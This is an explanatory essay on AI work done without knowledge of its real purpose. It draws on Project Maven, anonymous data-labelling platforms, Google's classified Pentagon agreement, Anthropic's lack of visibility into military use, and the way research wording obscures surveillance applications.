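# When researchers build AI capabilities without knowing their real purpose

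## What does it mean to build AI without knowing its real purpose?

Building AI without knowing its real purpose means developing a capability, such as a method for recognising people in video, without knowing its intended use. An employer or client may have described the work to the builders falsely, too vaguely to reveal the use, or not at all. Sometimes nobody has decided on a use yet. All of these cases can be called purpose-blind development. The question is whether it makes people worse at foreseeing misuse and at making what they build safe.

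In a hypothetical case, a city's transport department counts pedestrians using software and cameras above its pavements. The totals are too high because the software counts a person twice if they walk behind a bus shelter and come out the other side. The department hires a small team to fix the double counting. The team has the software compute a numerical description of each passer-by's appearance, store it, and compare every new arrival with the stored descriptions. If it finds a match, it doesn't count the person again. This corrects the totals, but it also lets an operator look up where a particular passer-by has been that afternoon. Once somebody attaches a name to a stored description, the operator is following a named person.

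Engineers call this ordinary technique person re-identification. The system compares a person with a "gallery" of people it has already seen and adds a new entry if nobody matches, as *Person detection and re-identification in open-world settings* (Brkljač and Brkljač, 2025) explains. That paper was written with shops and marketing in mind, though it notes that security is the most common setting for this kind of research. Counting people also leads engineers to the technique. A project on bus cameras in Nairobi and Kigali, described in *Recovering Origin Destination Flows from Bus CCTV* (2025), plans to re-identify passengers across cameras to avoid counting anyone twice.

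The overlap between counting and tracking has limits. Re-identification usually relies on people keeping the same clothes on, so it can match a person across an afternoon but not across a year. Even over short periods it makes mistakes, and Brkljač and Brkljač's system gave one person several identities when that person turned round. Because these errors make both counting and tracking less accurate, a client who keeps asking for a more accurate count is also asking, knowingly or not, for a better tracker, at least within the day.

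### Four ways of not knowing

The stated purpose of a piece of work is the use that the people doing it are told about, while the real purpose is the use intended by those who commission or control it. A team can be unaware of the real purpose in four ways, which differ in who knows what and whether anyone is being deceived. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) says that one party deceives another by getting them to accept a claim while not acting as though it were true. If the first party does act as though the claim were true, that is only persuasion.

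Suppose the transport department is a front for a police unit that wants to follow particular people, and the unit talked about pedestrian totals because they sounded harmless. The unit has deceived the team with a cover story, a false stated purpose that hides the real one. The team's own manager may believe the story and pass it on sincerely, in which case the unit is deceiving the manager too. A cover story is distinctive because the team doesn't sense that anything is missing, and people who think they know what their work is for have little reason to ask.

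Compartmentalisation means giving each person only the information they need for their own part of a project. It comes from military and intelligence work, where the reasoning is that a secret is less likely to leak if fewer people know it. An engineer on the pedestrian project, for example, would be told only to write a function that takes two numerical descriptions and returns a similarity score. Nobody has to lie, and the engineer knows that information is missing and can ask about it, even if the answer is no. Executives can also use compartmentalisation to keep engineers from understanding the full scope of their work, which *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) notes limits internal dissent over controversial projects. It becomes deception when a manager counts on the engineers to guess wrongly about what they haven't been told.

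An abstracted problem is harder to judge. The team gets a true description in general technical terms that leave out who will use the result and on whom, such as "link detections of the same object across video frames, with as few identity errors as possible". Research papers describe problems this way for good reasons. *Consistent Identity Association for Open-Vocabulary Counting in Videos* (2026) starts from earlier methods that count distinct pedestrians and extends the task to any category a user types in, which anyone would see as scientific progress on counting. A researcher who generalises a problem because the general version is more interesting deceives nobody, and may not know of a use either. But a client who removes the word "people" from the brief so that the team will not think about people is misleading them with true statements. The team can receive the same brief from either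 one.

Finally, the work may not have a particular use yet. A university group might develop a better way to match appearances, publish it and put the code online. Nobody is hiding the real purpose from the group, because none exists yet, and the group at least knows that the use is open. Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. One researcher described the possible applications of his team's optimisation procedure as "potentially endless", and he meant it as a virtue.

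Real projects can combine these. A client with a cover story might give an abstracted problem to a contractor, who splits it among staff who each see one piece.

### Dual use, misuse and hazard

Research or technology is dual use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Writers disagree about how much the maker's intention matters. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) adopts a broad definition in which the primary purpose is good, or at least not bad, and the developers do not intend the harmful secondary one. That definition becomes unreliable when the developers' idea of the primary purpose came from a cover story. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* ties dual use to the capability, whatever the researcher intends, so a team can apply its definition without knowing what the client wants. The line between good and bad uses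 can also blur as a technology moves into new settings. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) gives the example of a system for finding vulnerable people in a crisis, which might later be used to pick out "suspicious" behaviour.

Misuse is use that violates the purpose for which the makers built something. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), a survey of security research on language technology, uses a similar definition. Whether a use counts as misuse therefore depends on whose purpose is the standard. In the EU's AI Act, whose definitions are on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, "intended purpose" means the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use that departs from that purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. Both definitions depend on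 what the provider's documents say. If those documents repeat the cover story, following named people through the city counts as misuse even though the client ordered exactly that, and a conscientious team would unknowingly be guarding against its own client.

In the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for one widely taught method of hazard analysis, John Thomas defines a loss as the loss of anything stakeholders value, from a life to sensitive information. A hazard, in safety engineering, is a state of the system or a set of conditions that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Toxic gas escaping from a plant is a hazard even if the wind carries it out to sea. Engineers use hazard analysis to search systematically for such states so that they can prevent them. In Thomas's method, analysts first identify the stakeholders, ask what each has at stake, and turn each answer into a loss.

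One of Thomas's rules is that a hazard must be a state the designers want to prevent, so the same code can have different hazards depending on its purpose. "Aircraft in flight" could lead to a loss, but it is not a hazard because aircraft are meant to fly. Suppose a system has linked a passer-by to earlier sightings. If it is a pedestrian counter, this is normal operation, and the hazard is keeping the links after the count is done or joining them to names. If it is a tracker, keeping the links and joining them to names is normal operation, and a team would have to look for hazards elsewhere, in who may order a search or in what happens to a person whom the system mistakes for someone else.

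### Why AI work comes apart from its use

Any engineer can make a part without seeing the whole, but several features of AI make this unusually easy.

Methods transfer between tasks. Owusu and Sheshappanavar (2026) trace one example in *Object Counting Across Modalities*. From about 2013, each counting model learned to count one kind of object. A model trained on crowds had to be retrained to count cells on microscope slides, and anyone who worked on it knew it was for counting crowds. Since 2023, researchers have built counters that take the target as a typed phrase when the model runs, so the person who chooses what to count may be a stranger to the people who built the model. Owusu and Sheshappanavar warn that claims of generality have gone further than the testing supports, so methods transfer less smoothly than the papers suggest. Even work meant to make AI safer can transfer in this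 way. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment techniques (methods for making AI follow human intentions), describes those techniques as "purpose-agnostic tools".

The work also divides into data, model and application. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers collect and clean data, train a base model on it, refine that model, combine it with other components into a working system, and deploy the system. Different developers sometimes carry out different stages. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that puts several models behind a chat window with web access and content filters. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used only public documents to trace who supplies whom, starting from 36 model developers, and found about 9,700 organisations. It explains that specialisation is efficient but fragments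 responsibility. Software engineers have a similar long-standing ideal called modularity, which means building a system from self-contained parts that each hide their workings, so that nobody needs to understand the whole. Widder and Nafus found that their interviewees saw the range of possible uses narrow only as the work came close to a particular deployment.

Developers also reuse each other's models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and reconstructed family trees of models adapted from one another. One language model from IBM had 146 descendants over as many as five generations. The documentation, where a developer would describe a model's intended uses and risks, tended to get shorter in later generations, and about a third of the models had none. So the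 developer of a base model cannot predict how it will be used several adaptations later, and whoever adapts it at that point may not be able to find out what it was originally meant for.

According to *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023), many people regard computer vision as a neutral intellectual pursuit, separate from its applications. Yet the papers and patents read for the study often named tracking and counting human bodies as a purpose.

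### The claim, and two doubts about it

The worry about purpose-blind development is a chain of steps:

1. A team does not know the real purpose of what it is building.
2. So its members do not picture the users, the people affected or the setting.
3. So they miss the hazards that depend on those things.
4. So they build no safeguards against them.

Each step in this argument is an empirical claim that could be false on its own. Someone who has just built a searchable database of passers-by may well think of surveillance without being prompted. Some hazards may be visible from the capability alone, and people who set safeguards according to what research could enable are betting on this. A later firm, closer to the use, may also catch a hazard that the research team missed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons not to rely on later firms for this: suppliers keep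 what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality; they may not realise that they have created a risk; and some risks appear only when components from different suppliers are combined.

Widder and Nafus describe a similar chain with a different middle step. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they argue that modular work makes questions about context and misuse harder to answer, so people feel less responsible for asking them. On this account, the problem is more that engineers think these questions are someone else's job than that they can't imagine the harm.

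Knowing the real purpose may not help, which casts doubt on the whole claim. If an informed team would have built no safeguards either, the secrecy made no difference to safety. Widder and Nafus's interviews give this doubt some support. Their participants consistently acknowledged harms but placed the duty to deal with them elsewhere. A technical lead whose firm sold virtual-reality software to defence clients was glad that managers stood between him and the customers, because they let him "turn a blind eye". The survey of language-technology security found that most papers treat misuse as an afterthought, if at all, even though the field's whole subject is attack and defence. Noticing a risk is also different from having the means to act on it, a distinction the bioethicist Williams-Jones puts at the centre of dual-use ethics in *When Intent Isn't Enough*.

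But one engineer in the same interviews said he would really like to be told where his software was in use and for what purpose. Another saw from the videos that a job her client had called "object tracking" was the monitoring of garment workers, and her team neglected it until the client gave up. Twenty-seven interviews cannot show which reaction is more common, but they do show that knowing the purpose sometimes changes what people do.

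The other doubt is that general-purpose technology has no single purpose to know. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, go further and suggest calling many AI systems "omni-use". Their example is a language model from the open-source group EleutherAI, which the defence contractor Palantir adapted for a battlefield assistant. Trusilo and Danks found no evidence that the model's makers had designed it for conflict, so there was no military purpose to disclose when they built it.

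Trusilo and Danks still hold such developers responsible for reasonably foreseeable uses, whether or not anybody foresaw them, and they think that use in conflict is foreseeable for almost any civilian AI system. If they are right, a team with no fixed use in mind can still analyse a range of likely uses. The doubt has much less force against cover stories and compartmentalisation, because in those cases somebody has a particular use in mind and has kept it from the people doing the work. Even then, a team that learns the client's real purpose knows about only one use, and the code may be put to other uses after the client is gone.

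## How have AI workers been kept from knowing what their work was for?

In most documented cases, the people in charge left out the purpose of the work rather than giving AI workers a false one. Sometimes a client or employer did this to keep a project secret. More often, the workers found their tasks on a platform that routinely leaves out the client's name, whether the client is an air force or a maker of driverless cars. More recently, AI companies have supplied models to customers without being able to see how those customers use them. The evidence comes mostly from journalists, who relied on leaked emails, contracts and interviews with people who often wanted to stay anonymous.

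### Project Maven at Google

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. Software would identify as many as 38 categories of objects in the footage, including vehicles. Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* revealed in March 2018 that Google was involved. By then the military had reportedly been using Maven against the Islamic State for about three months.

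Google's own Maven engineers probably knew what the software was for. Gregory Allen, a think-tank researcher who had written about military AI, told The Intercept (*Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project*, 2018) that Maven's developers met the future users very early because they had to understand what those users would do with the software. But he was describing the programme's contractors in general, not Google's team.

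Google was already preparing data for Maven in October 2017, but many other employees seem to have heard of the project only in February or March 2018, when somebody shared information about it on an internal mailing list. That account comes from Conger and Cameron's anonymous sources. An excerpt on the AI Now Institute's website adds that an engineer, Liz Fong-Jones, drew attention to Maven in an internal blog post, according to colleagues who saw it.

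Google's contract ran through ECS Federal, a staffing company in Virginia, an arrangement that hid Google's role from the public. The Pentagon also refused to name Maven's contractors. This secrecy towards outsiders was deliberate, but it does not show that anyone meant to hide the work from Google's employees. Large companies often work for governments as subcontractors and don't announce every contract to all their staff.

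After the story broke, Google described its work narrowly. A spokesperson said the company was providing APIs for TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified data. The spokesperson added that the software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". A month later the EFF, a digital-rights group, pointed out that a letter from Google staff implied a larger role, with engineers directly assisting the project. The EFF also thought that a flagged person or object could, in some cases, become the target of a missile strike.

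Google's description could be true of the code and still mislead people about its use. The software only flags images, and someone else decides later whether to strike. An employee who relied on the phrase "non-offensive uses" would have had little reason to think about what happened after the review. The clearest misstatement to staff was about money. The Intercept (2019) reported that executives said the contract was worth $9 million, while internal documents showed that Google expected it to grow to $250 million. That misled employees about the project's size rather than its purpose.

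### The covered room at Clarifai

Clarifai, a New York start-up whose image-recognition software helped websites filter out nudity and doctors spot disease, also worked on Maven. NPR's *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons* reports that the Maven team sat in a windowless room with covered glass doors. In the summer of 2017 a sign reading "Chamber of secrets" appeared on the door, according to three people who saw it and spoke to WIRED for *Startup Working on Contentious Pentagon AI Project Was Hacked*. The sign was a joke about the rule that the team could not discuss its work with colleagues. Clarifai's chief executive, Matt Zeiler, said the contract required this compartmentalisation.

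People disagree about how much the team in the room knew. Zeiler told NPR that before anyone wrote code, he had briefed everyone he asked to take part. The company told Infosecurity Magazine for *Clarifai Tries to Clear Up News of Compromised Server* that it made sure employees understood their projects and regularly let them switch. But one person who had worked on the project said that many people in the room were not entirely clear about how their work would be used. NPR's fuller story, *When Technology Can Be Used To Build Weapons*, says this was because they were building the same technology as on their other projects. The team got an email only later, with some details and a brief mention of Project Maven.

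Both accounts could be honest. A manager can name the client and describe the task, such as detecting objects in aerial video, and still leave an engineer unsure whether the results will go into a map or a list of targets. But it is the chief executive's word against that of one anonymous employee, the executive has a reputation to protect, and no record of the briefing has become public.

Clarifai's other employees learned about the military work gradually. In January 2019, about a year and a half after the sign went up, an employee wrote an open letter asking about weapons. She says, and Zeiler does not deny, that he then told a staff meeting the company's technology would probably be used in weapons, including autonomous ones.

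### The people who drew the boxes

Before software can learn to find a truck in an aerial image, people have to mark the trucks in many examples. In October 2017, Google sent images for Maven to CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, which split such work into tiny tasks for people around the world. Some paid as little as a dollar an hour.

The Intercept obtained emails about the arrangement that show what the work was. In September 2018, Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, the company that ran the work, confirmed on the record to an Intercept reporter that the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. Their ignorance is therefore better documented than that of Clarifai's engineers. Nothing in The Intercept's account suggests that anyone told them afterwards. Google referred questions about later crowd work to Figure Eight, which did not reply.

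Pleskow did not describe this as a special arrangement for the Pentagon. Customers could choose to show their names, and most didn't. Former workers said they usually got some reason for a task, such as helping machines to recognise a product, but not the name of the company receiving the data. This is an abstracted problem in its simplest form, and it looks like ordinary commercial confidentiality. It also means that a client with something to hide doesn't need a cover story, because the platform offers every client the same anonymity and workers can't tell which ones are hiding something.

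### Data workers today

Much of the industry still works like this. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, reports that job listings very commonly identify a project only by a nickname or brief description and don't name the final client. One project, "Spoofy Doo", paid people in Egypt $50 to record videos that imitated security-camera footage. Workers often have to sign non-disclosure agreements. AFP (2025) also found these agreements to be common, and spoke to a data worker whose agreement barred her from naming her former employer. The terms of Appen, a large data-work company, tell workers not to discuss confidential information in outside groups. So a worker who notices an odd task can't easily compare it with what others have seen.

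Workers sometimes learn what their work is for from the client's name or from the task itself. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) looked at jobs on Toloka, a platform where people drew boxes around "human bodies" in a security-camera image of a girls' dance class. The boxes could have served almost any purpose, but a quirk of the platform showed who had commissioned each job. Two of the clients were NTechLab and Tevian, Russian companies whose facial-recognition software the workers were helping to train.

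In *Done Data Work?*, Krystal Kauffman (2026) describes labelling satellite and aerial images on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform from late 2016 for a requester called GeoHIVE. For years she marked cranes, whales and tortoises. Then GeoHIVE asked her to mark border crossings, and the examples showed footpaths and lone tyre tracks in a desert. She stopped after a few sets, looked up the requester and found that its owner, Maxar, had contracts with the US Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. She could see GeoHIVE's name all along, but the wildlife tasks had given her no reason to investigate it. Her account of the tasks is first-hand, but she inferred their purpose and does not know where her own labels went.

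Appen's workers had fewer clues to the purpose of their work. The Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), an investigation by the same Bureau, found $17 million of US military contracts with Appen between 2005 and 2020. One contract was for a database of Somali telephone conversations, which the buyer would use to build speech recognition. Another, worth $145,000, mentioned the Rivet Joint, an American spy plane. Ismail (a pseudonym), who had left Somalia as a child, transcribed Somali audio for Appen from a refugee camp in Kenya. He and his friends used to ask each other what the work was for. The clips were short and came in no particular order, and the platform hid even the project manager's name.

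His managers may not have been able to tell him. All nine former Appen managers the reporters interviewed said the company closely guarded the details of its military projects. One manager, who ran Somali teams, knew that some clients were military and understood the technical aims, but did not always know why the client wanted the data. He assumed the projects were mostly peaceful, but he felt uncomfortably close to a war on one of them and could not get further answers.

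The investigation found that Appen sold to the military without telling its workers. The reporters couldn't link Ismail's projects to a defence contract, so his transcripts may not have gone to the military. They also couldn't find out how the military used what it bought. They asked several military units for records, and one sent 720 pages that were entirely blacked out. Appen did not respond. The company also built up a catalogue of language data to sell to software developers, so some recordings may have had no fixed use when the workers made them.

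A client can have good commercial reasons for staying anonymous, but its anonymity leaves workers just as uninformed as if it were hiding a sinister purpose. Labelling instructions reveal what a company is trying to build. When Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, a major data-labelling company, Google said it would stop using Scale, reportedly so that Meta could not learn its strategy. Silva recounts this in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, which also maps at least 30 labelling suppliers to five technology companies. Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which suppliers they used.

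It is harder to say how many data workers don't know what they are training. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya about their working conditions, their exposure to graphic content and their employment by large technology companies. The listed topics did not include whether workers knew the purpose of their work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. It found that 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 54% were concerned about surveillance. These answers show that data workers think about the consequences of their work, but a worker could give them without knowing who the client is. The evidence that non-disclosure is normal therefore comes from interviews,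 listings and the industry's own descriptions, which agree but don't provide a percentage.

### Google's classified agreement

In the cases so far, someone further up the chain knew more about the work's purpose than the workers did. In 2026 it became clear that even the company at the top might not know what the work was for.

On 28 April The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models for classified work. Reuters, in *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026), attributed the report to one person familiar with the matter and said it could not verify the report. The next day Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cited its own source, who confirmed that a deal existed. Google's public-sector unit called the deal an amendment to an existing contract.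 The agreement's existence is therefore well supported, but some of the detailed terms depend on The Information's source.

According to these reports, the Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose", and Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. OpenAI, which has its own Pentagon agreement, says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety settings. Google's agreement says its technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), experts said the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect those limits. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at the institute LawAI, thought Google would have to remove any safeguard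 that blocked a lawful use.

Google defended the work in a statement to the Washington Examiner, saying it was proud to be among the companies supporting national security on both classified and unclassified projects (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026).

A developer's ability to see how its model is used depends more on the network than on the contract. With an ordinary online service, the developer runs the model on its own computers, so it can keep records, look for signs of misuse and close an account. Classified networks can be "air-gapped", with no connection to the public internet or the developer's systems. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that on such a network Google can't see users' questions, the model's answers, or the decisions people make with them. Google can test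 a model before handing it over and write conditions into the contract, but it can't check for itself whether anyone is keeping to them. Just before the deal became public, more than 580 employees warned in a letter of uses "without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

In a smaller decision, Google had withdrawn from a Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms, officially because it lacked the resources. According to The Next Web, records reviewed by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The reviewers had a specific use to consider, which they would not have if the only stated use were "any lawful government purpose."

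The air gap is a security measure on the customer's side and did not prevent Google's management from telling its own staff about the agreement. An anonymous researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, told Nolan that many colleagues were still unaware of it because Google had never clearly said that it was negotiating or had signed. An internal memo discussed military partnerships without explicitly acknowledging the deal. In 2018, word of Maven had spread through an internal mailing list. A former employee who resigned over Maven said that Google later closed many such lists, along with its internal social network. Google did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, so its reasons are unknown.

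The companies do know something about military uses. For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) sued to obtain more than 400 pages covering agreements that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed in July 2025. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes including warfighting and intelligence, and all four agreements provide for the companies and the Pentagon to share information with each other. Engineers who work directly with the Pentagon may therefore know a lot about the intended uses, even if they can't see individual queries and the people training the model know much less. Only one of the documents released so far, from OpenAI, covers deployment on a classified network, so the equivalent terms for Google are not yet public.

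Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, question whether the Pentagon gets enough data about the companies' proprietary systems to monitor how well they perform. The people who understand these systems can't see how they are used, and without enough data, the Pentagon can't fully examine them.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of US operations in Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. US Central Command has been using the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, in its operations against Iran. The platform uses Anthropic's model Claude and other AI tools to help generate "points of interest" and speed up decisions. Central Command says it struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

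In a Bloomberg interview in June, Emily Chang asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether Claude had played a role in the strike on the school. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he answered, explaining that the company did not have access. He said he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played. The report by Manson and Chang (2026), *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*, quotes him directly, so there is little doubt about what he said. It is good evidence of what Amodei knew, but it doesn't show whether Claude was involved.

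Amodei also said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies. He thought the military had obeyed the company's principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web, in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), objected that if you don't know how the model was used, you can't know whether anyone obeyed the principle. Amodei could reply that he was relying on how the military generally approves strikes, which he might know without knowing about this one. But then he was passing on the customer's assurance, which Anthropic had no independent way to check.

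Even if a person made the final decision, Anthropic's engineers would still need to know what part, if any, Claude played in it. Claude might have suggested the site, ranked it, summarised intelligence about it or had nothing to do with it. Each possibility would call for a different safeguard, or none.

Anthropic knew it had a military customer. Amodei supports military use within limits, and he argued that policy must remain with military decision-makers. He described a lack of visibility into one operation. But the Pentagon is investigating the strike and is much better placed than Anthropic to find out whether Claude played a part. In June, Amnesty International USA noted that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. The longer the Pentagon knows the answer without telling Anthropic, the more Anthropic's lack of knowledge results from a decision to withhold information rather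 than from a technical limit.

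## How can the wording of a research problem hide its use?

While data workers and subcontracted engineers depend on others to tell them what their work is for, academic researchers mostly write their own abstracted problems. These need only an input, a desired output and a way to score the result.

Suppose a police force wants to find one man in a shopping street. A computer-vision researcher calls him an "object", because the method that draws a box around a person also draws one around a suitcase. Finding him becomes a "detection", which is a box with a confidence score. The researcher also needs a way to compare methods, so the problem description refers to a benchmark instead of the police force. A benchmark is a public set of images with the right answers marked, on which anyone can try for a higher score. The description is still accurate, but a student who joins the project at this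 point can spend a year improving the score without hearing about the man or the police.

### People as "objects"

In a 2025 Nature study, Kalluri and colleagues tried to measure how much computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video, contributes to surveillance. They used more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference, covering 1990 to 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. They linked the papers to the patents using an existing database. Manual checks found over 99% of its links correct, though it missed about a fifth of the citations.

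The team then drew 100 pairs at random, each a paper from 2010 to 2020 and a patent that cites it. Six people, both computer-vision experts and outsiders, read the documents line by line, figures included. For each document, they recorded the most specific kind of human data the technology extracts.

| What the technology extracts data about | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, most often faces | 35% | 27% |
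| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Human spaces, such as homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other traces of a person, such as preferences | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified "objects", "images" or "text" | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human things | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to 90% of papers and 86% of patents, which are the study's headline figures. They count technology that can extract data relating to people, whether or not anyone uses it for surveillance. A method for identifying the furniture in a photograph of an office falls within the 90%. Bodies and body parts alone account for 71% of papers and 65% of patents. Because the sample included only papers that patents had cited, the figures don't describe computer vision as a whole.

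The fivefold rise comes from a separate, automated count. The team listed more than fifty words and classed a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained any of them. Surveillance patents cited half of the 664 papers from the 1990s that any patent cited, and 79% of the 2,327 such papers from the 2010s. The number of papers they cited therefore rose from about 330 to about 1,840. Most of that rise happened because patents cited three and a half times as many papers overall, while the share cited by surveillance patents grew by a little over half.

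The word list includes "surveillance", "prisoner" and "facial recognition", but also "hand", "office", "street" and "recommend". The team inspected ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable words such as "store", which often referred to computer memory. But a word that misleads in a quarter of patents would still pass all ten checks about 6% of the time, and one such word is enough to reclassify a patent. Unreliable words inflate the count in both decades, so they cast more doubt on the 50% and the 79% than on the rise between them, unless patents also became longer.

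The team noticed that some papers referred to people as objects or didn't mention them at all. One group wrote that it would "use the term objects to denote both interactional objects and human body parts". Another, writing about a surveillance system, used "moving object" for people, animals and vehicles. Both groups explained what they meant, but others didn't. One paper on classifying objects never mentions people in its text, but its first figure lists "person", "people" and "person sitting" among the classes, in 3-point type. Another paper, on finding the most noticeable regions of an image, mentions people in neither its text nor its figures. The team learned only from its datasets that the regions included people walking along a pavement.

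The use can gradually drop out of the wording without anyone meaning to hide it. Someone defines "object" to include people, the field gets used to the definition, and later researchers see no need to repeat it. Experienced researchers know that object detection covers people, but a newcomer may not.

Kalluri suspects that some of this was deliberate. In 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, Kalluri describes conversations with patent lawyers about a "concerted effort" to establish in law that "object" can mean a human, but the interview gives no example. Even if the lawyers are right, a patent applicant has a commercial reason to prefer the word, since a claim on detecting objects covers more than a claim on detecting people. Myra Cheng, another member of the team, thinks the word makes it easier for researchers to separate a method from its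 effects on people. That is plausible, but the study examined documents and did not test how the wording affects anyone's thinking.

The team also did not count how often authors use obscuring language. The closest figure is the row for unspecified data, which covers roughly one document in ten. In about two-thirds of the documents, the authors claimed or demonstrated that their technology works on bodies or body parts. Kalluri and colleagues stress that they studied uses that authors reported, so nobody can dismiss the results as misuse that the authors never imagined. The 90% figure is therefore mostly evidence of what researchers disclosed, at least to a careful reader.

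Paper titles have also become more explicit. Typical words were "shape", "edge" and "surfaces" in the 1990s, and "person" and "action" in the 2010s. Trinity College Dublin, where the co-author Abeba Birhane works, has stated that jargon has increasingly hidden surveillance. The team's examples show that such jargon exists, but the change in titles is evidence against an increase.

### What the word and the patent can't show

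A patent's citation of a paper is weak evidence of what the researchers intended. The patent typically comes out three or four years after the paper. Inventors cite earlier work for many reasons, sometimes to explain why their own method is better, and companies patent things they never build. Kalluri and colleagues claim more than a citation can show when they write that surveillance patents "used" a paper.

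Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, arrived at a far lower figure by counting only papers that named a task specific to watching people. They used software to identify the research tasks named in the titles and abstracts of about 260,000 English-language computer-vision papers from 2015 to 2019, and found that 5.5% named at least one of six such tasks. These included face recognition, crowd counting and person re-identification, the technique behind the pedestrian counter that can also follow someone. They left out "video surveillance" as too broad, along with general methods such as removing noise from images, which is useful for wedding photos as well as security footage. General-purpose tasks such as object detection appeared in about half of the papers from 2019.

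The 5.5% and the 90% are compatible. A paper with "object detection" in its abstract and pedestrians in its figures would count in Kalluri's study but not in Acharya's. It is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from such papers, because the teams also sampled different papers and defined their subject differently.

For much of this general-purpose work, "object" may be the right word. If a method works equally well on cells, cars and people, calling it a person detector would be less accurate. The training and test data are a better guide to a method's likely use than the word is. If most of the test images show pedestrians, the authors know something about that use that "object" leaves out.

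### "Basic research" with a battlefield in it

Researchers do basic research to understand something, without a particular application in mind, and applied research to find a practical use. The US Department of Defense has a separate budget category for each. Many academics see a moral difference between the two, and will take military money for basic research but not for work on weapons.

In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) argue that the label "basic" shelters researchers from moral questions they ought to face. They downloaded 46,175 funding calls from the US government's public grants website and kept the 9,292 from the Department of Defense. Keeping only PDF files left 7,187 documents from 2007 to 2023. To help choose which documents to read closely, they searched by keyword, grouped calls that the department reissues from year to year, and used software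 to sort passages by theme. They did not count how many calls fit their argument, and they present their analysis as indicative rather than comprehensive.

One main example is the 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship. It invites "ambitious 'blue sky' research" and quotes the US Department of Defense's definition of basic research, which excludes work with specific applications or products in mind. But the work must also be "related to long-term national security needs", and the programme aims at "future revolutionary new capabilities for DoD". In another call, the Army Research Office asked historically Black colleges and universities for research on lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It suggested that the results could help with "remote sensing over the battlefield, e.g., in support of field artillery targeting".

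According to Widder and colleagues, researchers who want such a grant have to learn to see their problems as the department does. Once funded, they can call the work basic and therefore unconnected to any use, which gives them "moral wiggle room". But a professor who has explained in a proposal how a project serves national security has already thought about its use. Calling the work basic may help that professor feel less responsible. It could also hide much of its purpose from a doctoral student who arrives two years later and reads the group's papers instead of the funding call.

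A description can be accurate and still protect a project from objections. Widder and colleagues found an example at Carnegie Mellon University, which gets 42% of its research funding from the Department of Defense. In a debate about such funding, its computer-science school distinguished weapons research from other research, and counted an autonomous tactical vehicle called Crusher as "non-weapons" because the university itself had not put any weapons on it. Google made a similar distinction when it said that its Project Maven software only flagged images for human review.

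Many of the calls have openly military aims. In 2019 DARPA, the department's advanced research agency, asked for technology that would provide "increased lethality in an era of eroding dominance". The Air Force Research Laboratory wanted "Autonomous Target Recognition", including the automatic handover of a target from a sensor to a weapon. The title of that call, "Air Delivered Effects", was vague, but its military purpose was clear from the text.

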